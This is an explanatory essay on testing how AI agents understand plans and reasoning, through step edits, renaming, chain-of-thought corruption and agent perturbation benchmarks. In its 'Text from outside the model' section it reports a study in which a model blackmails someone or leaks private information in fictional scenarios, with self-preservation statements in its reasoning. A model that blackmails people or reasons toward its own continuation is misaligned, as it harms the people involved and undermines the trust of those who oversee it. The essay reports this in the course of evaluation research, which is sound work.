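| Learned habit | "Boil the water" usually follows "fill the kettle" in written recipes, so its absence looks odd | Change the goal to cold-brewed tea, which doesn't need the step |
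| Solving the task afresh | The agent works out how to make tea and ignores the plan | Add a harmless instruction that nobody could work out from the goal, such as using the blue mug |

Solving the task afresh is only partly an alternative explanation to understanding. An agent that can reinvent the tea plan probably understands how to make tea, but its success is weak evidence of how it read the plan. Habit is also only partly an alternative, since experienced cooks rely on it too. Unusual situations make better tests because habit and understanding are more likely to lead to different actions there.

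### Asking directly which steps depend on which

The simplest way to test whether a model understands a procedure is to ask it about the steps. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses 57 recipes in which annotators had already marked the dependencies between steps. It asks models 2,840 questions of the form "Must Step 10 happen after Step 8?", and the correct answer is yes for exactly half.

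GPT-4o answered yes for 92% of the pairs of steps that depended on each other, but also for 81% of those that didn't. Its F1, averaged over the two kinds of pair, was 0.49, about what guessing would give. Among models that gave only an answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.60. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.73 when it also had to explain each answer, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 0.80.

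Lal and colleagues suspected that models were treating the order in which steps were listed as the order in which they had to happen. To check, they swapped two independent steps and asked the same question again. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent, at 84%, but its F1 was 0.49. Consistency means little on its own, because a model that answered yes to every question would be perfectly consistent.

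Some of the labels may also be wrong. In the paper's example of the swap, one step is to beat cream until it thickens, and the other is to add sugar and beat until stiff peaks form. The paper treats these steps as independent, on the grounds that the sugar goes into the dough. But stiff peaks form in whipped cream, not in dough, so the sugar step probably has to follow the cream step. A model that accounted for this would change its answer after the swap and lose marks for inconsistency. One doubtful example doesn't undermine the whole benchmark, but it does show that errors can come from the labels, even when people made them.

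Explanations are harder to grade than answers. Human raters gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 3.84 out of 5, which fell to 2.93 when explanations of wrong answers counted as zero. One explanation that earned full marks argued that, in a cheesecake recipe, a dish of boiling water must go into the oven after the biscuits are crushed. It cited the order of the recipe but did not explain why the water step requires crushed biscuits. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark for physical tasks, has a marking scheme that puts answers like this in its lowest band. To score well, an answer has to name the condition that the earlier step creates and the later step needs.

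These models are all old, but in 2026 Rahmani and colleagues tested newer ones on thousands of everyday procedures, using tasks that resemble perturbation tests. In one task, a step was missing and the model had to choose the right one from four options. In another, a step from a different procedure had replaced an original step, and the model had to find it. In a third, the steps were all shuffled. The models also wrote complete plans, which a trained judge checked for critical failures.

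| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Command A | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing step (guessing gives 25%) | 73.6% | 78.2% | 59.1% | 24.9% |
| Find the wrong step | 66.5% | 71.1% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Restore the exact order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 44.3% | 45.3% |
| Write a plan with no critical failure | 92.1% | 84.5% | 67.4% | 66.2% |

A model that can write a good plan evidently can't always repair one. Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote acceptable plans about equally often, but Command A was far better at filling in a missing step, while Qwen3 14B did no better than guessing. Qwen3 14B may have struggled with the question's format, although it did much better (53.9%) when the missing step was always the last one.

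The ordering scores understate how well the model ordered the steps. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its answers on the long ones were still close to the reference, with an average similarity of 76.6%. Some of the orders marked wrong would also have worked. The tea plan has three valid orders, so a model that picked one of them at random would match the reference only a third of the time.

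These scores fairly represent models from early 2026, though stronger ones have appeared since. They suggest that recent models have a good deal of procedural understanding, at least of familiar household tasks. But a model may have read hundreds of recipes for the same cake, so its score could partly reflect memory.

### Plans with unfamiliar names

Testers can reduce the help a model gets from familiar words by renaming everything. Classical planning problems state the preconditions and effects of every action, so a tester can rename "stack" as "melt", or as a random string, without changing which plans work. Conventional planning software gets the same results either way.

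*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes versions of Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. Early language models solved few of the renamed problems, and some solved none. Many researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar phrases rather than planning.

That conclusion no longer fits the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models two versions of each problem, one with ordinary names and one with random strings instead. They later added models from 2026.

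| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could still have relied on memory, because its reasoning showed that it often recognised a domain from the structure of the rules alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group after renaming. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, the drop should have been much larger in the four domains it didn't recognise.

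The words used in a planning problem still affect how well models solve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the renamed problems and still solved slightly fewer. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually renamed the terms of Blocksworld, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model in that study attempted every problem, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) went further and trained a model to choose the names that would cause the most failures. These names cut planning success by more than 70%, even though the models showed some grasp of the renamed domain.

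Replacing names with random strings only removes a helpful cue, while a misleading name adds a false one that the model has to keep ignoring. People would probably struggle too if "melt" meant "stack" for forty steps. Failing with misleading names is evidence that a model is easy to distract, and weaker evidence that it can't follow dependencies.

Renaming also works only because somebody has written down the rules. Replacing "boil" with a nonsense word in the tea plan removes the information about boiling. To use this control on an ordinary agent plan, the tester would first have to write out what each step requires and achieves.

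### Editing the reasoning before an answer

Researchers who edit the reasoning that a model writes before it answers have faced the same rival explanations. Lanham and colleagues asked whether this reasoning produces the answer or whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" shortened, corrupted and paraphrased models' reasoning, and also replaced it with rows of dots. The dots were as long as real reasoning but had no content, and they didn't raise accuracy. So the models weren't benefiting just from having more text to process before the answer.

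When made to answer without reasoning, a model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion on seven of the eight question sets. The reasoning also mattered less on easier addition problems. A model that can already answer a question has little need for its written reasoning, so a weak reaction to edits can be a sign of ability.

Scores based on these tests can miss a model's reliance on its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the dots test that replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer, only if the answer changes. A model that relied on its reasoning the first time but solved the problem again without it would get the lowest score.

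### When the right answer stays the same

The medical study by Xu and colleagues shows how much the results of these tests depend on what the tester measures. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions with 30 types of edit, 17 to the models' reasoning and 13 to the questions.

The study's main result comes from three groups of edits to the question: changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, and reversing a description such as "acute" or "mild". Among the 11 models whose reasoning could be read, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The study also reports that the reasoning mentioned the detail in 10.5% of cases, and that it mentioned the detail and the answer changed in 2.9% of all cases. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

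| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning doesn't mention the new detail | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |

The unchanged answers are not a concern in themselves, because the clinicians' review found that the original answer was nearly always still defensible. An exam question offers only a few options, and the new detail seldom makes a different one better.

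The reasoning is more troubling because it often ignores the edit. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still discussed acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. When answers did change, the reasoning didn't mention the changed detail about 85% of the time, so a doctor reading it couldn't have seen why the answer was different.

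Still, 72.9% probably overestimates how often models missed the edit. Reasoning can sensibly leave out a detail that doesn't affect the choice, and a model can take a detail into account without writing it down. A second measurement, in which a language model looked for the meaning of the new detail and not just the word, gave a similar figure of 74.3%. This measurement accounts for paraphrases, but not for details that the model used without mentioning them.

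When Xu and colleagues edited the reasoning itself, for example by deleting a step or swapping two, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models could still read the whole question, so they could have solved it again. The reasoning also wasn't helping much, so damaging it couldn't lower accuracy much. Across nine of the models, asking for reasoning first changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 percentage points compared with asking for the answer alone. Most of these models were small, and the results may not hold for harder problems or for today's leading models.

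### Shortened and shuffled reasoning

Competition mathematics is a better test, because models rarely get the answer without working through the problem. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning that three models had written for problems in mathematics, programming and science. They shuffled the reasoning or removed parts of it, then gave it back to the model that wrote it. In the main tests, they also started the model's answer with words such as "Thus, the answer is", so that it had to answer immediately.

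The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B.

| Reasoning returned to the model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0% | 55.9% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| All words shuffled | 77.7% | 0.3% |
| None | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| None, but free to write more before answering | 28.3% | 49.0% |

The last two rows measure re-solving directly. OLMo solved almost none of the programming problems when it had no reasoning and couldn't write any. When it could write freely, it solved nearly as many as it had with its original reasoning. A tester who deleted the reasoning and let OLMo write freely would see a small drop and might conclude that the reasoning had hardly mattered. The size of this error depends on the model, since the other two recovered much less, reaching only 23.2% and 4.2%.

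Chen and colleagues conclude that line order makes almost no difference, and put the loss at under half a percentage point across all three subjects. Their own programming results contradict this, with losses of 2.5 to 9.6 points.

Mathematics and programming probably differ because the model has to take different things from the reasoning. Finished mathematical working usually contains the answer, a single number that shuffling doesn't change. Consistent with this, hiding every digit cut accuracy to zero, whereas removing every letter lowered it by only 1.3 points. A program is a long answer whose parts have to be in order. The mathematics result shows that a model can find an answer in shuffled reasoning, which is much easier than using that reasoning to work the answer out.

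### Text from outside the model

A tester who writes a new sentence into a model's reasoning may also underestimate how much such sentences matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail somebody or report wrongdoing by exposing private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run, and all three kinds had little effect on average.

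The researchers then tried resampling. They stopped the reasoning at the same points, had the model write many possible next sentences, and kept those that expressed doubt or ethical concern. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, and some kinds eliminated the unwanted behaviour completely. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence had no visible effect on the text that followed 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a resampled one.

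The resampled sentences fitted the context better and may also have been more specific, so their origin wasn't the only difference. But the objection is serious for any test that relies on handwritten edits, because a small reaction may mean that the idea didn't matter, or only that the sentence looked out of place.

Deleting an idea once may not keep it out, because a model can write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed an idea each time it came back and counted how many removals it took to keep it out. Statements about self-preservation went away after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. This difference only became clear in runs where the idea never came back, since deleting each sentence once had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

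An influence can also be spread over many steps. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They then inserted longer and longer portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model usually became gradually more likely to choose the wrong answer, so deleting any single sentence would probably have shown very little.

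Resampling can also show which steps depend on which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) removes one earlier step, has the model regenerate a later step, and asks a second model to rate how similar the new version is to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or lower counts as evidence that the earlier step influenced the later one, and 8 or higher as evidence that it didn't. A tester could do the same with a plan by removing "boil the water", having the planner regenerate the later steps, and seeing which ones change. The tester would also have to regenerate steps with nothing removed for comparison, because models rarely write the same sentence twice.

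### Whether models notice the edits

A model that understood its reasoning might be expected to notice when a step was missing. Napa and colleagues found that models were generally poor at telling whether their reasoning had been edited. They also told the models how one step had been changed and asked which step it was. On a set of general-knowledge questions, all four models found a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time, but they found an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

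The models detected edits in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for text that seemed odd and had no special knowledge of what they had written. Without a warning, they did no better than chance.

These failures are weaker evidence against understanding than they seem. A good rewording leaves no error to find, and long reasoning is so repetitive that deleting a sentence may leave no gap. A gap is much more obvious in a plan that goes straight from "fill the kettle" to "pour the water into the mug" without boiling the water. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to delete only steps that the rest of the reasoning depends on and doesn't repeat.

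The study covered only openly available models because the companies behind the leading closed models don't let outsiders insert edited reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether stronger models do better.

### From reasoning to plans

With plans, too, an agent that behaves the same after a step is deleted may have worked the step out again, so a tester could wrongly conclude that it had ignored the step all along. This doesn't apply to information that nobody could work out, such as a company's rule that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval. If a tester deletes that rule and the agent still asks for approval, it is more likely acting from general caution or habit than reconstructing the rule.

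The tolerance for shuffled lines mostly doesn't carry over to plans, because reordering steps can change the result, as when an agent pours the water before boiling it. The programming results are probably a closer guide.

The strength of the objection to outside text depends on who wrote the plan. Agents usually receive plans from a person or another program, so outside text is normal, and an edited plan needn't look stranger than the original. When an agent writes its own plan and the tester changes it halfway through a job, the edit may clash with what the agent has already written. In that case, the tester could have the agent write the plan many times and look for versions that happen to leave out the step. Those versions may differ in other ways too, so they work better as a check on the edited plan than as a replacement for it.

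Carrying out a plan also gives an agent feedback that an exam question does not. An agent that skips the boiling step may touch the cold mug, or read an error message, and go back. This shows that it can respond to a problem, but not that it saw the problem in the plan. The tester should therefore record whether the agent restored the step before or after the first sign of trouble.

The most convincing test would ask the system to predict the effect of an edit before the plan is run. The tester gives it an unfamiliar procedure with the rules written out, and asks which later steps will fail if a certain step is removed, and why. The tester then runs the edited plan with a simple program that follows it literally, and compares the result with the prediction. Finally, the tester changes the situation so that the same step no longer matters, for example by starting with a kettle already full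 of boiling water, and asks again. A system relying on habit or a preference for longer plans would give the same answer both times.

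## How the choice of edits changes the conclusion

Deleting, merging and rewording a plan's steps shows how a system handles those three edits. Other kinds of damage to the plan can make the same system look far more or far less robust, and can reverse the ranking of two systems.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, a different group from the one that edited medical questions, compared many kinds of damage on the same tasks. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The APEX-Agents tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while the Toolathlon tasks are long jobs across several software applications. Each edit changed one of four targets:

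- the user's request
- the procedure, such as a rough plan, a policy or a skill file
- the context carried over from an earlier conversation
- the tool contract, which lists the available tools, what they do and what inputs they take

Each edit removed information the task needed, added irrelevant information, or made something incorrect. Applying these three types of edit to four targets gives 12 kinds of edit. In a coding example, the edits to the procedure drop a required approval, leave an obsolete review process beside the current one, or change "test before merge" to "merge before test". Each model attempted every task once without an edit and once with each kind of edit, for a total of 300 edited runs per model on each benchmark.

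### Different benchmarks, different weak points

Xu and colleagues report losses relative to the clean score, which is the score without any edit:

relative loss = (clean score − edited score) / clean score

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Toolathlon had the larger relative loss, although APEX-Agents lost more points (15.3 against 6.6). The relative loss is probably the fairer comparison, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't. Toolathlon's loss is 29.9% if it is calculated for each of the ten models separately and then averaged.

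The table lists the models from the smallest loss on APEX-Agents to the largest, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% (1) | 28.1% (6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.4% (2) | 24.7% (5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% (3) | 12.6% (2) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.1% (4) | 31.7% (7) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 15.5% (5) | 48.1% (9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% (6) | 11.6% (1) |
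| GLM-5.2 | 27.4% (7) | 55.6% (10) |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% (8) | 22.1% (3) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.1% (9) | 40.8% (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% (10) | 23.6% (4) |

The two rankings are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation is about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

A model's clean score is also a poor guide to how much edits will lower it. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents without edits, but edits lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score nearly three times as much. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a test of agents on scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 had higher clean accuracy than Claude Opus 5 (96.41% against 89.07%) but lost more when the task contained an invalid premise.

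The most damaging edit changed too. This result rests on the five models with separate scores for every kind of edit on both benchmarks.

| | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging target | Procedure | User's request |
| Most damaging type | Redundant information | Missing information |
| Most damaging combination | Incorrect procedure, by a small margin | Missing information in the user's request, by a large margin |

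On APEX-Agents, several combinations of target and edit type did similar damage, so the most damaging edit didn't combine the most damaging target with the most damaging type. On Toolathlon, one combination did much more damage than the others. A tester who only deleted information would have found the main weakness on Toolathlon but missed the most damaging type of edit on APEX-Agents.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that noise in tools hurt agents more than noise in users' requests. The choice of edits explains the apparent contradiction with the Toolathlon result. The user noise in *AgentNoiseBench* mostly affected how requests were expressed, and agents could often repair it with common sense, but they can't recover a deleted fact that only the user knows.

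The comparison between types also depends on how much each edit changes the plan. Xu and colleagues often told the model writing the edits to add at least 300 words of redundant text. "Missing" edits usually drop one item, and many "incorrect" edits are recoverable slips, such as a misspelling or a wrongly capitalized tool name. Redundant text may therefore look worse on APEX-Agents partly because there was more of it. Testing neutral filler of the same length, like the irrelevant skills that Yang and Fan used, would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of redundancy.

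### When the agent can ask for what is missing

An edit that makes a task impossible is a poor test of robustness, because every agent fails. Xu and colleagues therefore had a separate language model check that each edit changed only the chosen target, kept the goal and correct answer the same, left at least one route to the answer, and didn't stop the task from running. If an edit failed any check, the system generated a new one.

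The agent can't always work out a deleted fact, so for deletions a simulated user could supply it, but only if the agent asked.

One APEX-Agents task asks how much value an acquisition adds to the company making it. The calculation uses the multiple of earnings at which investors value the buyer (17.1), the multiple the buyer is paying (4.5), and the target company's earnings ($466 million):

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

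The edit deleted the 17.1 from a plan sketch in the earlier conversation. The agent then calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The request's instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant was a hint that they mattered, but the agent dismissed it as irrelevant. The agent could have asked the user or reread the slide deck, where 17.1 appears twice.

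If the agent has no user to ask, a removal test measures whether it already knows the missing step or can find it. If a user is available, the agent can also succeed by noticing the gap and asking a good question. An agent that fills in "boil the water" without asking may do well in the tea test but badly in a test with a user, where guessing gives a confident wrong answer.

The rule rewards asking, so an agent that asks about everything could score well without noticing anything. To catch this, the tester should count the questions the same agent asks on intact tasks, which are equivalent to a judge's false alarms. The tester also has to decide in advance whether an agent passes if it finds 17.1 in the deck without asking, which for most purposes it should.

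### Silent errors and error messages

Small edits to a tool contract can do more harm than large ones. Xu and colleagues examined 67 tool edits with one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. One rewrite described the tool for reading text files as working only with certain file types.

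They suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, so the agent looks for another way. A tool with a false description still runs, and the agent gets no error message to alert it to the misunderstanding. That seems plausible, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to a net loss of four successes in 19 runs for rewritten descriptions, one in 19 for removed tools and one in 23 for fake tools. The groups also contained different tasks.

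A larger experiment gives better evidence that silent errors are worse. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made tools fail in four ways across 400 tasks. A tool returned either an error message or a wrong result that looked normal, and the fault either affected only the first call or persisted. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed with a standard prompt and with one that warned it about tool failures.

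| Tool behaviour | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.00% | 76.25% |
| Error message, first call only | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| Error message, persistent | 27.00% | 39.50% |
| Wrong result, first call only | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Wrong result, persistent | 6.00% | 25.25% |

Temporary error messages lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance by less than one percentage point when the warning was included, while silent wrong results lowered it by more than 70 points when the warning was left out. A tester could truthfully report either figure as the model's robustness to tool failures.

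Success rates also don't show how many extra tokens an agent may use to recover from edits. Hunyuan-3-High used an average of 73% more tokens per successful run when its inputs were edited. The median barely changed, because the increase came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating itself.

### The audit of 30 failures

To find out whether agents notice edited inputs, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed without the edit. In 27 of them, the agent never suggested that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it stated the problem, decided it couldn't finish and stopped, without asking the user or checking the source. The agent didn't suspect in any of the 30 runs that an instruction, the context or a tool had been altered.

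The most common first mistake was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it through to the answer, which happened in 13 runs. In other runs, the agent invented an identifier, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or reached the opposite of the conclusion the evidence supported.

These are all failures, so they can't show how often the model noticed an edit and recovered. They come from one model and only 13 tasks, and some may be due to chance. The agent can also suspect something without writing it down.

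The audit also covers the two benchmarks unevenly. On Toolathlon, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell by 6.6 points, or about 20 successes over 300 runs, and the audit includes 20 failures. On APEX-Agents, it fell by 41 points, or about 123 successes if all 300 runs were scored, but the audit includes only ten failures. Partial credit may explain some of the gap, because a half-right answer lowers the score without necessarily counting as a failure. Still, the ten runs can't account for much of the loss on APEX-Agents, and that loss was the reason for choosing this model.

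### What 25 tasks can show

For each model, the 300 edited runs on each benchmark come from only 25 tasks, and each task has a single clean run. If that clean run succeeds by luck, all 12 edits for that task will look harmful.

Low scores on Toolathlon make this worse. Qwen3.8-Max completed three tasks in the clean runs, a score of 12%. Its edited score was 7.1%, a loss of 40.8%. With the same edited score, the loss would have been 11% if it had completed two tasks in the clean runs, and 56% if it had completed four. A difference of one task is therefore enough to move this model from the top of the Toolathlon ranking to the bottom.

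The 25 Toolathlon tasks aren't a random sample of the benchmark's 79 either. Xu and colleagues used the tasks for which the clean run and all 12 edited runs finished within their computing budget. Tasks may have been more likely to be excluded if edits made their runs very long.

Some differences between the two benchmarks' rankings are probably noise, since the losses measured on both are imprecise. The evidence that every model lost performance on both benchmarks is stronger than the evidence for any model's exact rank. Showing that agents' weak points differ between kinds of work would require more tasks and repeated clean runs.

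Xu and colleagues also conclude that the target of an edit matters more than its type. Kinds of edit that shared a target tended to harm the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.45, but this is only slightly higher than the 0.37 for kinds that shared only a type and the 0.39 for kinds that shared neither. The targets also overlap, because the "context" edits in the paper's detailed examples all altered a plan sketch inside the earlier conversation, much as the procedure edits altered a plan outside it.

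### Surface noise and changes of meaning

*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares two kinds of edit to mathematics problems and questions that require several pieces of evidence. Zhang and Guo call paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing" edits, and they call changes to order or formatting and added distractions "presentation" edits. Both kinds were supposed to keep the question's meaning and correct answer, so the experiment can't show how agents react when the meaning changes, or whether they distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones.

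The final answer differed from the agent's answer to the original question more often for paraphrases and synonyms. With edits matched for the number of characters changed, the rate was on average 19.69 percentage points higher across 68 combinations of model, question set and agent design. It was higher in 64 of them.

The average gap was smaller, at 11.10 points, in the 48 combinations without a Qwen model. If both averages were calculated in the same way, the other 20 combinations must have averaged about 40 points. A Qwen model also wrote the original edits and judged the answers. When Zhang and Guo had a model from another family write the edits for eight combinations, the order of the gaps was almost unrelated to the original order (a rank correlation of 0.14). When they had a model from another family judge a sample of the answers, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

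They then tested an eleventh model, Qwen2.5 14B, which they had not used to develop their explanations. The gap was only 0.84 points on average. They retracted four earlier claims:

- Agents depart from their original reasoning earlier after a paraphrase or synonym. The new model departed slightly later.
- Agents correct themselves less often after these edits. The rates were 2.40% for paraphrases and synonyms and 2.00% for the other edits, a difference that chance could explain.
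- The gap depends on how many routes a problem has to its solution. None of the three comparisons within a question set supported this.
- The gap grows steadily with a model's accuracy. Among combinations with at least 65% accuracy, there was no clear relationship.

One pattern remained. After a paraphrase or synonym, the new model usually started in the same way, but from the second step onwards its reasoning drifted further from the original, and the drift lasted 0.17 steps longer. This is a small effect in one model. The changed rankings are probably more useful to someone testing plans, because they show that two sets of edits of the same kind can give different results if different models write them.

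### Failures that the usual three edits miss

Suppose an approved refund plan has five steps: look up the order, check that it is eligible, calculate the refund, issue it, and email the customer. A simple judge checks whether each of these actions appears anywhere in the new plan. It could do very well on the usual edits, because it detects missing steps and recognises merged or reworded ones. It would also accept every plan in the table below.

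| Edit | What changes in the plan | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Added step | "Close the customer's account" appears after the refund | The customer loses the account |
| Duplicated step | "Issue the refund" appears twice | The customer gets the money twice |
| Reordered steps | The eligibility check comes after the refund | The check comes too late to stop the payment |
| Wrong dependency | The refund step uses the order total from the first step instead of the calculated refund | The customer gets back a fee that the shop should have kept |
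| Wrong tool | The step still reads "issue the refund" but calls the store-credit tool | The customer gets credit instead of money |

The structural metrics could also miss some of these. If all *n* reference steps match and the plan gains *a* unmatched steps, Chain F1 is 2*n*/(2*n* + *a*). The refund plan could gain three harmful steps and still score 0.77, above the alarm threshold of 0.75 that Kanda and colleagues recommend.

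Generated plans do contain these faults. *GNNVerifier* (2026), which presents a tool for checking and correcting such plans, sorts their errors into wrong tools, missing tools, links between incompatible tools, compatible links that contradict the user's request, and a remainder that includes redundant tools. Only missing tools correspond directly to step removal.

The two kinds of faulty link need different tests. If a refund step receives the customer's name where it needs an amount, a program can detect the mismatch. But a program that checks only the format would accept the order total in place of the correct refund, because both are amounts of money. Similarly, a program that checks whether a tool exists can reject a made-up name, but it would accept store credit even when that is the wrong tool.

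Some checks are possible before the plan runs. The checker in *Prefix Executability* (2026) rejects plans that call unavailable tools, ignore stated preconditions or use information before collecting it. The marking scheme in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also has a category for steps that need data the agent hasn't obtained yet. A tester can see whether such checks work by moving "look up the order" to the end of the plan without removing or rewording any step.

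The test should also include incorrect inputs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted a wrong input in a valid format and compared the result with a clean run of the same task. For the refund plan, the equivalent would be inserting another customer's order number.

Each of these edits also needs a harmless counterpart. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a test of systems that check agents' records, gives a good example. One edit adds a claim that the agent did something it never did, and its control adds a claim that the record supports, so both make the text longer but only the first adds a falsehood. In the refund plan, the tester could duplicate "look up the order" as a control for duplicating "issue the refund", since looking up an order twice normally does no harm.

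### How an average can hide opposite results

The invented figures below show how much two agents' success rates fall, in percentage points, after six kinds of edit. Both agents complete 80% of tasks with the intact plan. Agent A is good at filling gaps but carries out almost any instruction. Agent B depends more on the plan but checks unusual instructions against the goal.

| Edit | Agent A | Agent B |
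|---|---|---|
| Step removed | 4 | 19 |
| Steps merged | 2 | 10 |
| Step reworded | 3 | 7 |
| **Average of the usual three** | **3** | **12** |
| Harmful step added | 24 | 5 |
| Steps put in the wrong order | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong tool named | 18 | 8 |
| **Average of the other three** | **18** | **9** |
| **Average of all six** | **10.5** | **10.5** |

A tester who uses the first three edits will recommend agent A, and one who uses the other three will recommend agent B. Averaging the results of all six edits makes the agents look equally robust, although they need different safeguards.

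The average depends on the mix of edits. If *w* is the share of test items that use the usual three edits, and each group is evenly divided among its edits, the average losses are:

agent A = 3*w* + 18(1 − *w*) = 18 − 15*w*

agent B = 12*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 + 3*w*

The two agents lose the same number of points when *w* is 0.5. With 70% of items from the usual three kinds of edit, agent A loses 7.5 points and agent B loses 11.1. With 20%, agent A loses 15 and agent B loses 9.6. The agents are the same in both tests, so which one does better depends on the mix of edits the tester chose.

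Real models can show nearly the same pattern. In the question-answering tests from *Brittlebench*, adding spaces, quotation marks and similar characters around a prompt lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and that of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 5.39. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.01 points and Qwen3-4B's by 0.07. The average losses across the two edits are 2.51 and 2.73 points, so the models look almost equally robust. The researchers read the two models' answers differently, which may have affected the comparison. But reversals seem to be common, since a single kind of edit changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases.

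A team that knows how often each fault occurs in its own plans can weight its results by those frequencies. It should still report the separate results, because the frequencies may change with the next model and a rare fault, such as paying a customer twice, can cost more than many common ones.
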